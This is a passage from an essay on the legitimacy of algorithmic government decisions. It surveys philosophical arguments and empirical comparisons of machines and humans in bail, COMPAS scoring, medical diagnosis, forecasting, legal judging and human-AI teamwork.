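- People vote for the answer they believe is correct, and not for the one that suits them.

It matters as much here as it did for automated decisions that errors are independent. If voters' errors have a correlation of only 0.01, perhaps because many of them read the same newspapers, a majority vote among 10,001 people is right about 58% of the time, and adding more voters hardly helps.

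If voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote can be more accurate than a machine that outperforms every individual voter. Matching a machine that is right 95% of the time takes about 6,800 such voters if each is right 51% of the time, but only about 65 if each is right 60% of the time. Consulting many copies of the machine wouldn't make it more accurate than the electorate, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

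Participation therefore improves accuracy when many people each have separate evidence about the same question, such as whether a new renewal form makes sense to the people who must fill it in. The theorem is no reason to poll strangers about one claimant's unusual payslip, which only the claimant can explain.

The philosopher Fabienne Peter describes a town considering a bridge, where the only open question is whether the design is stable, and the town engineer can tell. Voting on the engineering would be pointless and dangerous. Peter draws a dilemma from such cases. If somebody knows the right answer, the town should follow that person. If nobody does, nobody can show that voting tends to find it, because even checking that voters are right more than half the time requires known answers.

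Supporters of machine decisions face the same dilemma, since they too need an agreed standard to show that a machine is more accurate. They could test a procedure on questions with settled answers and assume that it does about as well on disputed ones. That assumption is reasonable for forecasts, such as how many people a new bridge would serve, but much less convincing for whether a town should spend its money on a bridge or a school.

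### From knowing better to being in charge

David Estlund, an American philosopher, worked out the case for rule by the knowledgeable in order to show where it fails. Danaher reconstructs it in four steps:

1. Some outcomes are better than others regardless of how people reach them, and the legitimacy of a public procedure should depend on those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know more than others about how to reach them.
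3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, concentrating authority in those people makes legitimate government more likely.

Estlund disputes the third step because knowing best does not by itself give anyone a right to command. A doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat but can't order the patient to eat it. Estlund thinks power over people who disagree needs a justification they could reasonably accept, in terms they can understand. Experts often can't provide one, because they know more than they can explain or because the public can't follow the explanation.

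It is a short step from experts to machines. The knowledgeable need not be a permanent ruling class, since a society could defer to different people for different decisions, simply because they are better at them. It could defer to software for the same reason. Danaher's own argument therefore has three further steps:

5. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
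6. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's opportunities to do either.
7. Therefore, reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates step 6 with Amazon's "chaotic storage", in which software puts each item on whatever warehouse shelf has room. Workers know the purpose is to save space and time, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. Danaher fears that public decisions will go the same way, moving from systems that people can follow to systems that nobody can.

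Danaher argues that a government that uses force against its citizens must let them examine and challenge the factors it relies on, though not every technical detail. On this view, a general understanding isn't enough, such as knowing that a tax authority's software picks out likely evaders but not how. Designers could try to make the factors clear, but Danaher sees three obstacles. Companies and agencies have legal grounds for keeping their systems secret, programs that learn from data often produce rules that even their programmers can't explain, and each algorithm works in combination with many others. If the programmers do understand everything, the public is again ruled by a small group of experts.

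Step 6 describes a tendency, and it doesn't hold for software that simply applies a published income limit. The argument is strongest against systems that learn their own rules and affect someone's liberty or income, such as a risk score for bail or a fraud detector for benefits. Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should give up even these systems. They can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and careful design might make them less biased than officials. Danaher expects a difficult trade-off and doubts that human review or any other single remedy would resolve it.

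Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, disputes the link between opacity and legitimacy in step 5. Volkov argues that secret government is illegitimate because people who govern in secret go on to violate their duties to the public and the public's rights, not because of the opacity alone. An algorithm does not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so the standards that philosophers developed for human rulers apply to it with less force. Opponents of algocracy therefore need a new argument.

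This reply works best against the idea of an algorithm that governs with no one responsible for it. A benefits agency keeps its duties when it buys software. If it stops someone's payments and cannot say why, it has failed in its duty to give reasons, whether or not there was a reason for the program's output.

### If a machine could find the best policy

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, asks what would be left of the case for human politics if machines were simply better at making policy. Sætra imagines a society that finds a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. The box takes goals and constraints and returns policies. It has significantly outperformed human experts in rigorous tests, and nobody can work out how it reasons. The argument for using it has three premises:

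1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics.
2. It should carry out the policies that are best by that standard.
3. AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas of science, engineering, and complex social and economic questions.

Sætra assumed the third premise in order to ask whether performance was the only obstacle to such a government. He did not think the AI of 2020 could support one, and he called the argument void until AI could. He considered five objections and replied to each.

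| Objection | Sætra's reply |
|---|---|
| People need political activity to live well. | Most people take little part now, and a politics about basic values might be easier to join. |
| A government without participation is not legitimate. | People would still choose the values, and could help to design the algorithms. |
| Machines are not moral, so they should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. | That would also rule out self-driving cars and automated loan decisions. The real issue is who answers for the result. |
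| Nobody can understand the machine. | Politicians don't fully understand their economists either, and can judge both by results. |
| Nobody is accountable. | A human council could supervise the machine, or the law could hold its producers responsible. |

Sætra adds that a machine might escape some objections to human experts. Estlund pointed out that giving graduates extra votes would favor particular social groups and bring in their biases. A machine belongs to no social class, though Sætra accepts that it can pick up biases from its makers and its data.

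The first two replies depend on separating a society's values from the means of pursuing them, which is hard. Almost everyone values both health and education, but that doesn't settle how many infections would justify closing schools for a month. People would have to answer thousands of such questions, and so still do most of the work of politics, or let the box choose values for them. Sætra's argument is strongest for decisions whose trade-offs are few and easy to state. One of Sætra's examples is setting speed limits and traffic lights, where the aims are to keep traffic moving and reduce casualties.

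Sætra's paper concentrates on harms to political participation and sets aside privacy, surveillance, bias, inequality and the loss of freedom. It accepts that people may fear errors they could neither detect nor correct, and that giving power to AI partly means giving it to the companies that build it, most of which want to maximize profits. A real system would therefore need constant monitoring, a way for people to take over in a crisis, and public control of the society's goals. Many models trained on normal behavior performed poorly during Covid-19, for example. According to the University of Oslo, Sætra's lesson is that people who care about human involvement in politics may need stronger arguments for it.

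Political scientists have objected that politics has no agreed standard of correctness, so a machine has nothing to optimize. A lender's software can learn from past borrowers because the lender knows which of them repaid. No comparable record shows which abortion law was correct, because the two sides disagree about right and wrong, not about a forecast. Even when nearly everyone shares a goal, such as less crime, a policy's effects may take years to appear and be hard to separate from those of other causes, and by then voters may want something different. Major political decisions also rarely recur under similar conditions, so there are few past cases to learn from. Elections and parliaments let people choose goals and change them later, whereas an algorithm needs somebody to set its goal first.

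This objection rules out machine decisions about war, abortion law and other matters where people dispute the goal. It does not rule them out where the goal is clear and stable and similar situations recur. These conditions closely resemble Coglianese's preconditions of a clear goal and enough data. Benefit renewals mostly meet them. Bail cases are frequent enough, but people disagree about their goal.

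Sætra leaves the goals to the public, so the remaining dispute is about policies that mix goals and means, such as taxes. One of Sætra's examples is the AI Economist, a system that found tax policies that raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulation. Few people would object to a policy that improves both. But at some point more equality starts to reduce output, and the simulation can't determine how much output to give up.

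### Decisions a society must make for itself

In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) imagines a system called Landru that learns what people want from surveys and social media, then designs policies that people generally consider far better than their politicians' own. Politicians begin to copy its proposals. When one politician eventually departs from its advice, with bad results, the angry public votes in a referendum to let Landru make every policy automatically. Landru responds immediately to changes in opinion and gives everyone's views equal weight, so it does better than a parliament by the usual measures of responsiveness and good government.

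Slater argues that the decisions still lack the public's authorization. An employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking can reasonably feel wronged, even if the employer would have ordered the same furniture a week later. If the employer had told the assistant to decide such things alone, the assistant would have done nothing wrong, but the employer would still have had no part in the choice. Slater thinks that a society in this position loses some of its autonomy, or control over its own affairs. The referendum that put Landru in charge doesn't restore it, because voting once to hand over all later decisions is different from making them.

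This argument does not depend on accuracy, so no improvement in the machine can answer it. Machines can still draft policies, and the public keeps its autonomy if it then authorizes them, perhaps in a vote. Slater adds that the public must understand what it is approving, which requires an AI that can explain its proposals.

Slater's argument applies most clearly to laws, major policies, and decisions such as going to war. A society doesn't need to authorize each benefit renewal, just as an assistant doesn't need permission to choose the font for a letter. It is less clear which decisions in between the argument covers. Slater suggests that the use of algorithms in sentencing and in sorting job applications may also deserve suspicion. But legislatures already leave many rules to agencies, and the public never votes on most of them, so the argument needs some way to tell which decisions are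 important enough to require public authorization.

In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, a December 2025 essay in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Michael Livermore argues that automating government purchasing is risky because it involves more than comparing bids on price and quality. He was responding to Albania's plan to let an AI select its public suppliers. An official who gives a contract to a relative is corrupt, but contracts may also go to a community that is just beginning to gain a place in politics, and may help local officials form alliances against the people in power. Software designed to eliminate favoritism could eliminate these uses of contracts too, and a governing coalition could use apparently neutral criteria to secure its own position.

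Livermore argues more broadly that liberal democracies need friction. Officials argue, delay and demand reasons, and judges block orders, which makes it harder for anyone to abuse power. Livermore calls a system without this resistance an "algoarchy" and uses "algocracy" for algorithms that support institutions still run by people, a narrower meaning than elsewhere in this discussion. Putting a person in the loop wouldn't be enough, because isolated clerks who click "approve" all day can't provide this resistance. Democracies need to protect institutions in which people can disagree with each other and with their superiors.

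Many people would find this an unconvincing defense of an individual procurement decision. A company that made the best bid and lost has a fair complaint, whether the contract went to a minister's cousin or to a useful political ally. Friction protects bad officials as well as good ones. Livermore accepts that Albania's corruption may justify more automation there, and that automation is tolerable in some government functions.

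The argument is more persuasive when applied to many decisions together. Automating one purchasing office does a democracy very little harm, but if every office that awards contracts, issues permits and pays benefits ran on software under central control, a government that wanted to punish its opponents would need far fewer people to cooperate. An agency that considers only its own error rates would miss this risk. People's ability to refuse also matters in a single decision when the order is grave enough, as when a government tells soldiers to fire on a crowd.

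### A right to a human decision

None of these arguments shows that each person has a right to have a human decide their case. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq examines whether any other argument does. Huq considers decisions that governments make in large numbers and with enough past data for useful predictions, such as decisions about welfare, bail and sentencing. This excludes many questions that courts now settle at trial. Because people design every automated system, a right to "some human involvement" would mean almost nothing. Huq therefore takes the right to mean that a human judges the case after the machine has classified the person.

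Huq finds that machines often produce fewer false positives and false negatives than people on tasks both can do, which would favor the machine on grounds of accuracy. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. People made the choices instead and found far fewer defective pipes. A machine's errors may fall more heavily on one racial group, which Huq treats as a serious problem, but human decisions can have the same fault and more errors overall.

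Huq thinks American law offers little support for a right to participate for its own sake. Criminal defendants may represent themselves, but only within strict formal limits, and most rely on a lawyer. Huq concludes that the law protects the choice of a representative, not personal involvement. This argument doesn't seem decisive, because a lawyer speaks for the client, and a defendant whose lawyer could say nothing would lose something important. Huq also admits having no complete answer to the claim that the state's legitimacy depends on personal participation, but does not find the claim compelling.

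An impersonal machine may be less humiliating than a human decision-maker, although people often assume that a human decision shows more respect for their dignity. Huq points out that a person may have to stand before a powerful stranger who discusses their failings in public, ranks them in a few minutes and perhaps takes a dislike to them. Which process feels less humiliating probably varies from person to person, so this argument supports giving people a choice more than it supports one rule for everyone.

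Huq gives the most weight to the argument that people need a chance to give reasons. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. A general right to human review might catch other errors like this, but Huq replies that reviewers would also change some correct results to wrong ones, and that reviews need funding. If reviewers add more errors than they remove, the people the right was supposed to protect end up worse off.

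That last reply depends on how well reviewers perform, which experiments can test. Huq also considers whether the state owes people a reasoned and individual decision, and whether machine decisions harm society as a whole, and finds that neither concern justifies a general right. The proper limits on machine decisions depend on what the technology can do.

Huq prefers a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court, to a right to a human decision. In statistics, a score is calibrated if its predicted risks match actual rates, so that about 20% of the people it rates as having a 20% risk go on to do what it predicted. Huq's right is also meant to address unfair procedure, invasions of privacy and discrimination, and it would encourage governments to improve faulty systems.

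Calibration alone would be a weak guarantee. In the earlier example of 1,000 benefit reviews, 100 people no longer qualified, so a tool that gave everybody a 10% chance of being ineligible would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Even a good system that is right about groups of people can be wrong about Catherine Taylor, who would need some way to get her own record corrected. Huq's proposal would keep people involved, since a judge would decide whether the machine met the standard, but it would move their involvement from the individual case to the system. One ruling could then help thousands of people, though a single applicant may struggle to bring a claim.

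### Which decisions should be democratic

If people are to have their say mainly over the system, somebody has to decide which systems justify the trouble. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, suggest criteria for this. They wrote them for decisions about AI, such as how safe a model must be before a company releases it, and they have in mind an organization that can currently decide alone. The moral case for giving up some of that power is stronger when:

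- the decision has costs or benefits for other people that the organization does not bear
- those people cannot easily or reasonably avoid the effects
- the effects are large enough to justify the cost of a democratic process

The criteria also work reasonably well for other decisions. A rule about who qualifies for health insurance meets all three, because the officials who write it rarely depend on it, the people who do depend on it can't choose another government, and millions of them may gain or lose cover. So does a decision to go to war. The design of a parking ticket affects drivers who can't opt out, but not enough to justify assembling a representative group of citizens to discuss it. Hiring software may or may not meet the criteria, depending on how common it is, because an applicant can avoid one employer's system but not a system that every employer in the industry uses.

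Democratic processes also vary in how much power they have. Ovadya and colleagues describe six levels. At the first, the organization decides alone. At the second, the public advises it. At the third, the public writes a decision that takes effect unless the organization vetoes it, and at the fourth, the public's decision is binding. At the fifth, certain events automatically trigger a binding process, and at the sixth, the public also controls when and how such processes happen. A benefits agency that consults the public on its error trade-offs and then makes the decision itself has reached only the second level.

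The paper warns against giving binding power to a process whose participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative. It does not specify exactly which decisions should be democratic, and its three criteria do not mention accuracy. Peter's town could hold a binding vote on whether to build a bridge, where to put it and who should pay, and still let the engineer, or a machine that is better at the calculations, determine whether it will stand.

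## Tests of machines against human decision-makers

Huq's case for machine decisions depends on how accurate machines are, and psychologists began testing this long before courts used software. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as whether a parolee would reoffend or how a student would do at college. Meehl contrasted the clinical method, in which a professional studies the case and forms a judgment, with the statistical method, in which a formula combines facts about the case using fixed weights. In all but one study, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better.

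In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared predictions by formulas with predictions by professionals. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. In the median study, the formula was right 73% of the time and the professionals 68%. Depending on the method of counting, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and professionals in 6% to 16%. Experienced professionals did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones.

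Professionals did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. This is a problem for the argument that hearings make decisions more accurate, since an interview is the closest thing to a hearing in these studies. But judging someone's character is different from checking a fact that only they can explain, such as an odd payslip.

A five-point advantage is modest but can be worth a lot. If an error costs $5,000 and human review costs $20, the advantage puts the threshold in the earlier formula at $270 a case. Not every study finds such an advantage. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that simple diagnostic rules were rarely better than doctors' judgment. Usually either the rule or the doctors missed fewer diagnoses while the other gave more people the all-clear, and no rule beat the doctors on both.

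### Bail decisions in New York

Bail is a harder test, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013, including about 760,000 cases in which a judge decided whether to release the defendant before trial. Judges released roughly three-quarters of the defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a program on some of the cases to predict who would fail to appear, using the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race or sex. They then tested it on other cases.

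Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Jailed defendants may differ from released ones with similar files, because judges see things that the file leaves out. Suppose judges tend to release young men whose families come to the courtroom and jail those who arrive alone. If family support makes people more likely to return, a program that learns only from the released men will underestimate the risk that the jailed men would have missed court.

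Differences between judges help with this problem. Cases reached New York's judges more or less by chance, so a lenient judge and a strict one saw similar defendants. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each judge sees 100 people:

1. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court.
2. The program ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, and the researchers pretend to jail the riskiest 10. They know what all 10 did, because the judge really released them.
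3. If 6 of those 10 missed court, 12 failures remain among 80 released defendants.

The program and the strict judge have now released the same number of people from similar groups, but the program's choices led to 12 failures and the judge's to 15. On the real data, the program could match the stricter judges' reduction in failures while jailing about half as many extra people.

This comparison can test only the jailing of more people, since no records show what would have happened to people whom even lenient judges jailed. The study's best-known estimates are based on the program choosing among all defendants. "Crime" would fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail would fall by up to 41.9% with the same amount of crime. In the New York analysis, crime mostly means missed court dates. These estimates are less secure than the comparison between judges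 because they depend on an assumption about how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

Judges may also have had other aims. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant cares for small children has not necessarily misjudged the risk. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US government digest of the study, notes that the researchers simplified the choice to release or detention and left out whether to set bail and how much. But Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the program put in the riskiest 1%, and that more than half of those released missed court. These releases are hard to explain by other aims.

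The economist Ashesh Rambachan later developed a test that makes weaker assumptions. It checks whether any consistent set of preferences, combined with information missing from the data, could explain a judge's choices. According to Courthouse News, nothing of this kind could explain the choices of at least 20% of New York judges, so those judges were making systematic mistakes about risk. The figure is a minimum, and it doesn't show that the other judges predicted well, but it is still more modest than the headline estimates. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, although judges could in principle combine its advice with private knowledge.

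### COMPAS and its critics

The program in the New York study was a research model, whereas COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts have used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, in 2016. COMPAS made errors at a similar overall rate for Black and white defendants. However, the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) explains that among defendants who were not re-arrested, about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a high-risk score.

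The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of re-arrest whatever the defendant's race. Both sides were largely right about the numbers. The next table uses an invented tool and two groups of 900 people to show how this is possible.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 600, of whom 360 reoffend (60%) | 300, of whom 180 reoffend (60%) |
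| Rated low risk | 300, of whom 90 reoffend (30%) | 600, of whom 180 reoffend (30%) |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 240 of 450 (53%) | 120 of 540 (22%) |

A high rating means the same thing in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to get one if they are in Group A. This happens because half of Group A reoffends, compared with 40% of Group B. When reoffending rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no tool or judge can equalize both the meaning of a rating and the rates of the two kinds of error. A more accurate tool reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it, so someone has to choose which kind of equality matters more.

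Julia Dressel and Hany Farid questioned the accuracy of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). They recruited people online and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 Broward County defendants, giving their age, sex, charge and criminal history. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years and learned after every answer whether they were right. Pooling the answers of 20 people per defendant gave an accuracy of 67%, against 65% for COMPAS. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

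In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants got no immediate feedback. Judges normally work without it too, and may never learn what happened to a defendant. Algorithms also did better when the descriptions contained more risk factors.

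In some of these tests, the algorithms approached 90% accuracy and people managed about 60%, but those figures can exaggerate the difference in skill. Where violent offenses are rare, a tool can score well by predicting that nobody will commit one, like the benefit system that renewed everybody. People who don't know how rare such offenses are will predict far too many unless feedback teaches them the rate. Together, the two studies suggest that ordinary people can match a mediocre tool when they get constant feedback on simple cases, which is a better argument against buying COMPAS than against statistical prediction.

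### Medical diagnosis in 2026

The gap between machines and human decision-makers is now much larger in some medical tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system organizes language models into a simulated panel of doctors that proposes diagnoses, requests information and revises the diagnoses. An earlier paper on the project, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reported that this arrangement raised the accuracy of off-the-shelf models by an average of 11 percentage points.

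The test is designed to imitate the process of diagnosis. A doctor or an AI system starts with a little information about a patient, then decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full record and reveals only what the doctor or system requests. Another AI system compares the final answer with the documented diagnosis.

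ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) gives the results for the two sets of cases.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 more typical emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The machine's advantage was 47 points on the harder cases and about 34 on the more typical ones. Its accuracy was nearly the same on both sets, while the doctors did worse on the harder set. Cases with many clues and rare diseases seem to favor a system that can consider them all at once.

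The doctors' working conditions account for some of the gap. In the 2025 version of the test, 21 generalists scored 19.9%, but they could not use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. In the 2026 study, doctors scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Reference materials therefore closed 14 points of a 61-point gap. The study did not include teams of specialists, to whom a generalist would normally send a patient with a baffling illness. Their absence matters less for the emergency cases, where the machine still led comfortably.

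A larger uncertainty is whether the result would hold in a hospital. The Gatekeeper answers from a tidy written record, whereas a patient may forget a symptom or be too embarrassed to mention it. All the patients were also ill enough for a hospital admission or a journal article, so the scores are little evidence of how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. Similarly, Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that a pregnancy test evaluated on teenagers might not work as well for middle-aged women.

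Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who examine the same patients independently. Until there are results from real patients, the *Science* study is strong evidence that machines can reason from a medical record better than a generalist working alone. It is much weaker evidence about the system's effect on patients' health, which also depends on treatment. It also did not test whether a doctor using the system would do better than the doctor or the system alone.

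### Forecasting public events

Governments also have to judge matters that no file covers, such as whether a neighboring country will hold an election on time. Forecasting tournaments test this kind of judgment. Participants assign probabilities to events, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so an 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Averaging scores over hundreds of questions separates good forecasters from lucky ones, which a single score can't do.

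Machines caught up with the best human forecasters during 2026. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals.

| Period | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
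| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least as much about 94% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best bots.

The Metaculus Cup is a contest open to people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was in first place on 20 August. AI systems finished first and second in September, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026). No AI had won the contest before.

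Another comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, many of which concern one-off events. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and that estimate becomes less reliable over time.

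Market questions are also a weak test because ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's current price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Someone who copied the price would have outscored nearly everybody, so parity on these questions partly means that both sides knew when not to change the price. An official deciding whether to evacuate a town usually has no such price to start from.

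Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it settled that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, such as "Will the Democrats win the next election?", and asks how far this success extends to other kinds. One other kind is the conditional question, such as how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Decisions mostly depend on conditional questions, because a government wants to know what will happen if it acts and what will happen if it doesn't, but it can observe only one of these outcomes. The same problem arose with bail decisions in New York, but there researchers could compare hundreds of thousands of cases that had reached different judges by chance.

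### Language models as judges

People disagree about what a judge should be trying to do, a difficulty that diagnosis and forecasting mostly lack. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already tested on 31 US federal judges. The experimenters varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the human judges.

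The same researchers' *Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested the newer GPT-5 on a dispute about which state's law governed a car accident. The model reached the legally correct result 100% of the time, compared with 52% for federal judges.

The machine is far more accurate than the judges if accuracy means following the law as written. Some of the judges' departures may have been mistakes, and a litigant who loses because a judge misread the statute has good reason to prefer the machine. But a judge may also depart from a rule because it would produce an injustice that its drafters did not foresee. Scoring that decision as an error assumes that the judge should have followed the rule anyway, which people have long disputed. The experiments show that language models are good at applying the law as written, but not how much of a judge's job that is.

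### Outcomes that nobody could predict

More information helped the machine in the medical and recidivism tests, but it hardly helped anyone in the Fragile Families Challenge. Sociologists at Princeton had data from a study that followed children in more than 4,000 American families from birth, with nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family up to the child's ninth birthday. They invited other researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main caregiver had lost a job. The results appeared in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik and colleagues, 2020).

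None of the 160 teams predicted the outcomes well. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and only about 5% in the other outcomes. They were barely better than a basic model with four inputs chosen by an expert. The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the truth, which suggests that the poor results were not due to any particular method.

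Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to learn why their outcomes were hard to predict (*The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, 2024). Some errors came from events that happened after the data ended or that no survey had asked about. Others came from having too few families to learn complicated patterns from. Better methods and more data can reduce only the second kind. *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens and colleagues, 2023) showed that they can do so for some outcomes. Its model, life2vec, was trained on the health and employment records of Denmark's population, about six million people, and predicted early deaths better than life tables and earlier methods did.

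The challenge is old, and current systems might score better on it. Their success at forecasting doesn't show that they would, because they can search the news for clues about an election but not about whether one child's mother will lose her job. Where a file contains little information about the future, a machine and an official who both rely on it will be wrong about equally often. The threshold in the earlier formula then falls to the cost of the official's time, so even a modest value for participation is enough to justify keeping the official.

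Complex cases with many relevant facts, such as a rare disease, favor the machine if those facts determine the answer. When the facts determine very little, the gap between machine and human performance almost closes. When people disagree about what the answer should be, as they do about judging, the size of the gap depends on whose standard the tester uses.

### Predicting a convenient stand-in

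A machine's advantage over people, even if large and well measured, may apply only to a proxy for what the decision is about, as with the hiring software described earlier. COMPAS's critics and defenders both used re-arrests to measure reoffending, but an arrest also depends on where the police patrol. Two people can commit the same offense, and if only one is arrested, only that person is recorded as a reoffender. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would reproduce that difference.

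*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program was supposed to find the sickest patients, but it predicted how much they would cost because cost was easy to measure. Less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Testing how well the program predicted cost would not have revealed this bias. The researchers estimated that correcting it would raise the Black share of patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

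In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang and colleagues argue that this is a general weakness of systems that predict a person's future in order to make a decision about them, and that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. In bail cases, for example, a program that predicts missed court dates treats the risk as a fixed fact about the defendant, but some people miss court because they forget. In *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020), Alissa Fishbane and colleagues found that text message reminders cut missed appearances by about a fifth among New Yorkers facing minor charges. Even a perfect ranking of defendants by risk would not have shown that reminders could help.

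Human decision-makers also use proxies, as when an employer judges applicants by their confidence in an interview rather than by how well they would do the job. The objection to proxies is strongest when a test compares people with a machine on the outcome the machine was built to predict. A judge who was weighing a defendant's children, job and danger to a former partner will look inaccurate next to a program designed to predict only court attendance.

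### Questions without an answer key

Sentencing, like abortion law, has no agreed standard for a test to use, because a prison sentence may be meant to punish, to deter and to protect the public, and people weigh these aims differently. Researchers could check how often a machine's sentences match those of experienced judges, or how often the public approves of them, but this would only measure agreement or popularity. A test can still show that a machine gets facts wrong or treats identical cases differently, but it can't show that a five-year sentence was correct.

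Accuracy on very rare events is hard to test even when everyone agrees on the standard, as the 3/n bound implies. Suppose that one machine puts the chance that a report of incoming missiles is real at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. After 12 false alarms in a row, both would look well calibrated, because such a run has a probability of 89% if the first machine is right and 99% if the second is. It would take hundreds of alarms to tell which was right, and the difference might matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to retaliate.

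## Experiments in which people and machines decide together

Most accuracy tests have people and machines work separately, but in many organizations an official sees a machine's recommendation and then decides. To find out whether this works, researchers compare the pair either with the human alone or with whichever of the two does better alone. Suppose an official is right 70% of the time, the machine 90%, and the official with the machine's advice 80%. The advice has helped the official, but the agency would have made half as many mistakes by always following the machine's recommendation.

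If the law requires a human to decide, an agency may only need to know whether the human does better with the machine than alone. An agency that is free to automate also needs to know whether the human and machine together do better than the machine alone.

### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only experiments with generative AI.

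| | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the human alone | +0.64 (370 results) | +0.53 (1,955 results) |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 (370 results) | −0.35 (171 results) |

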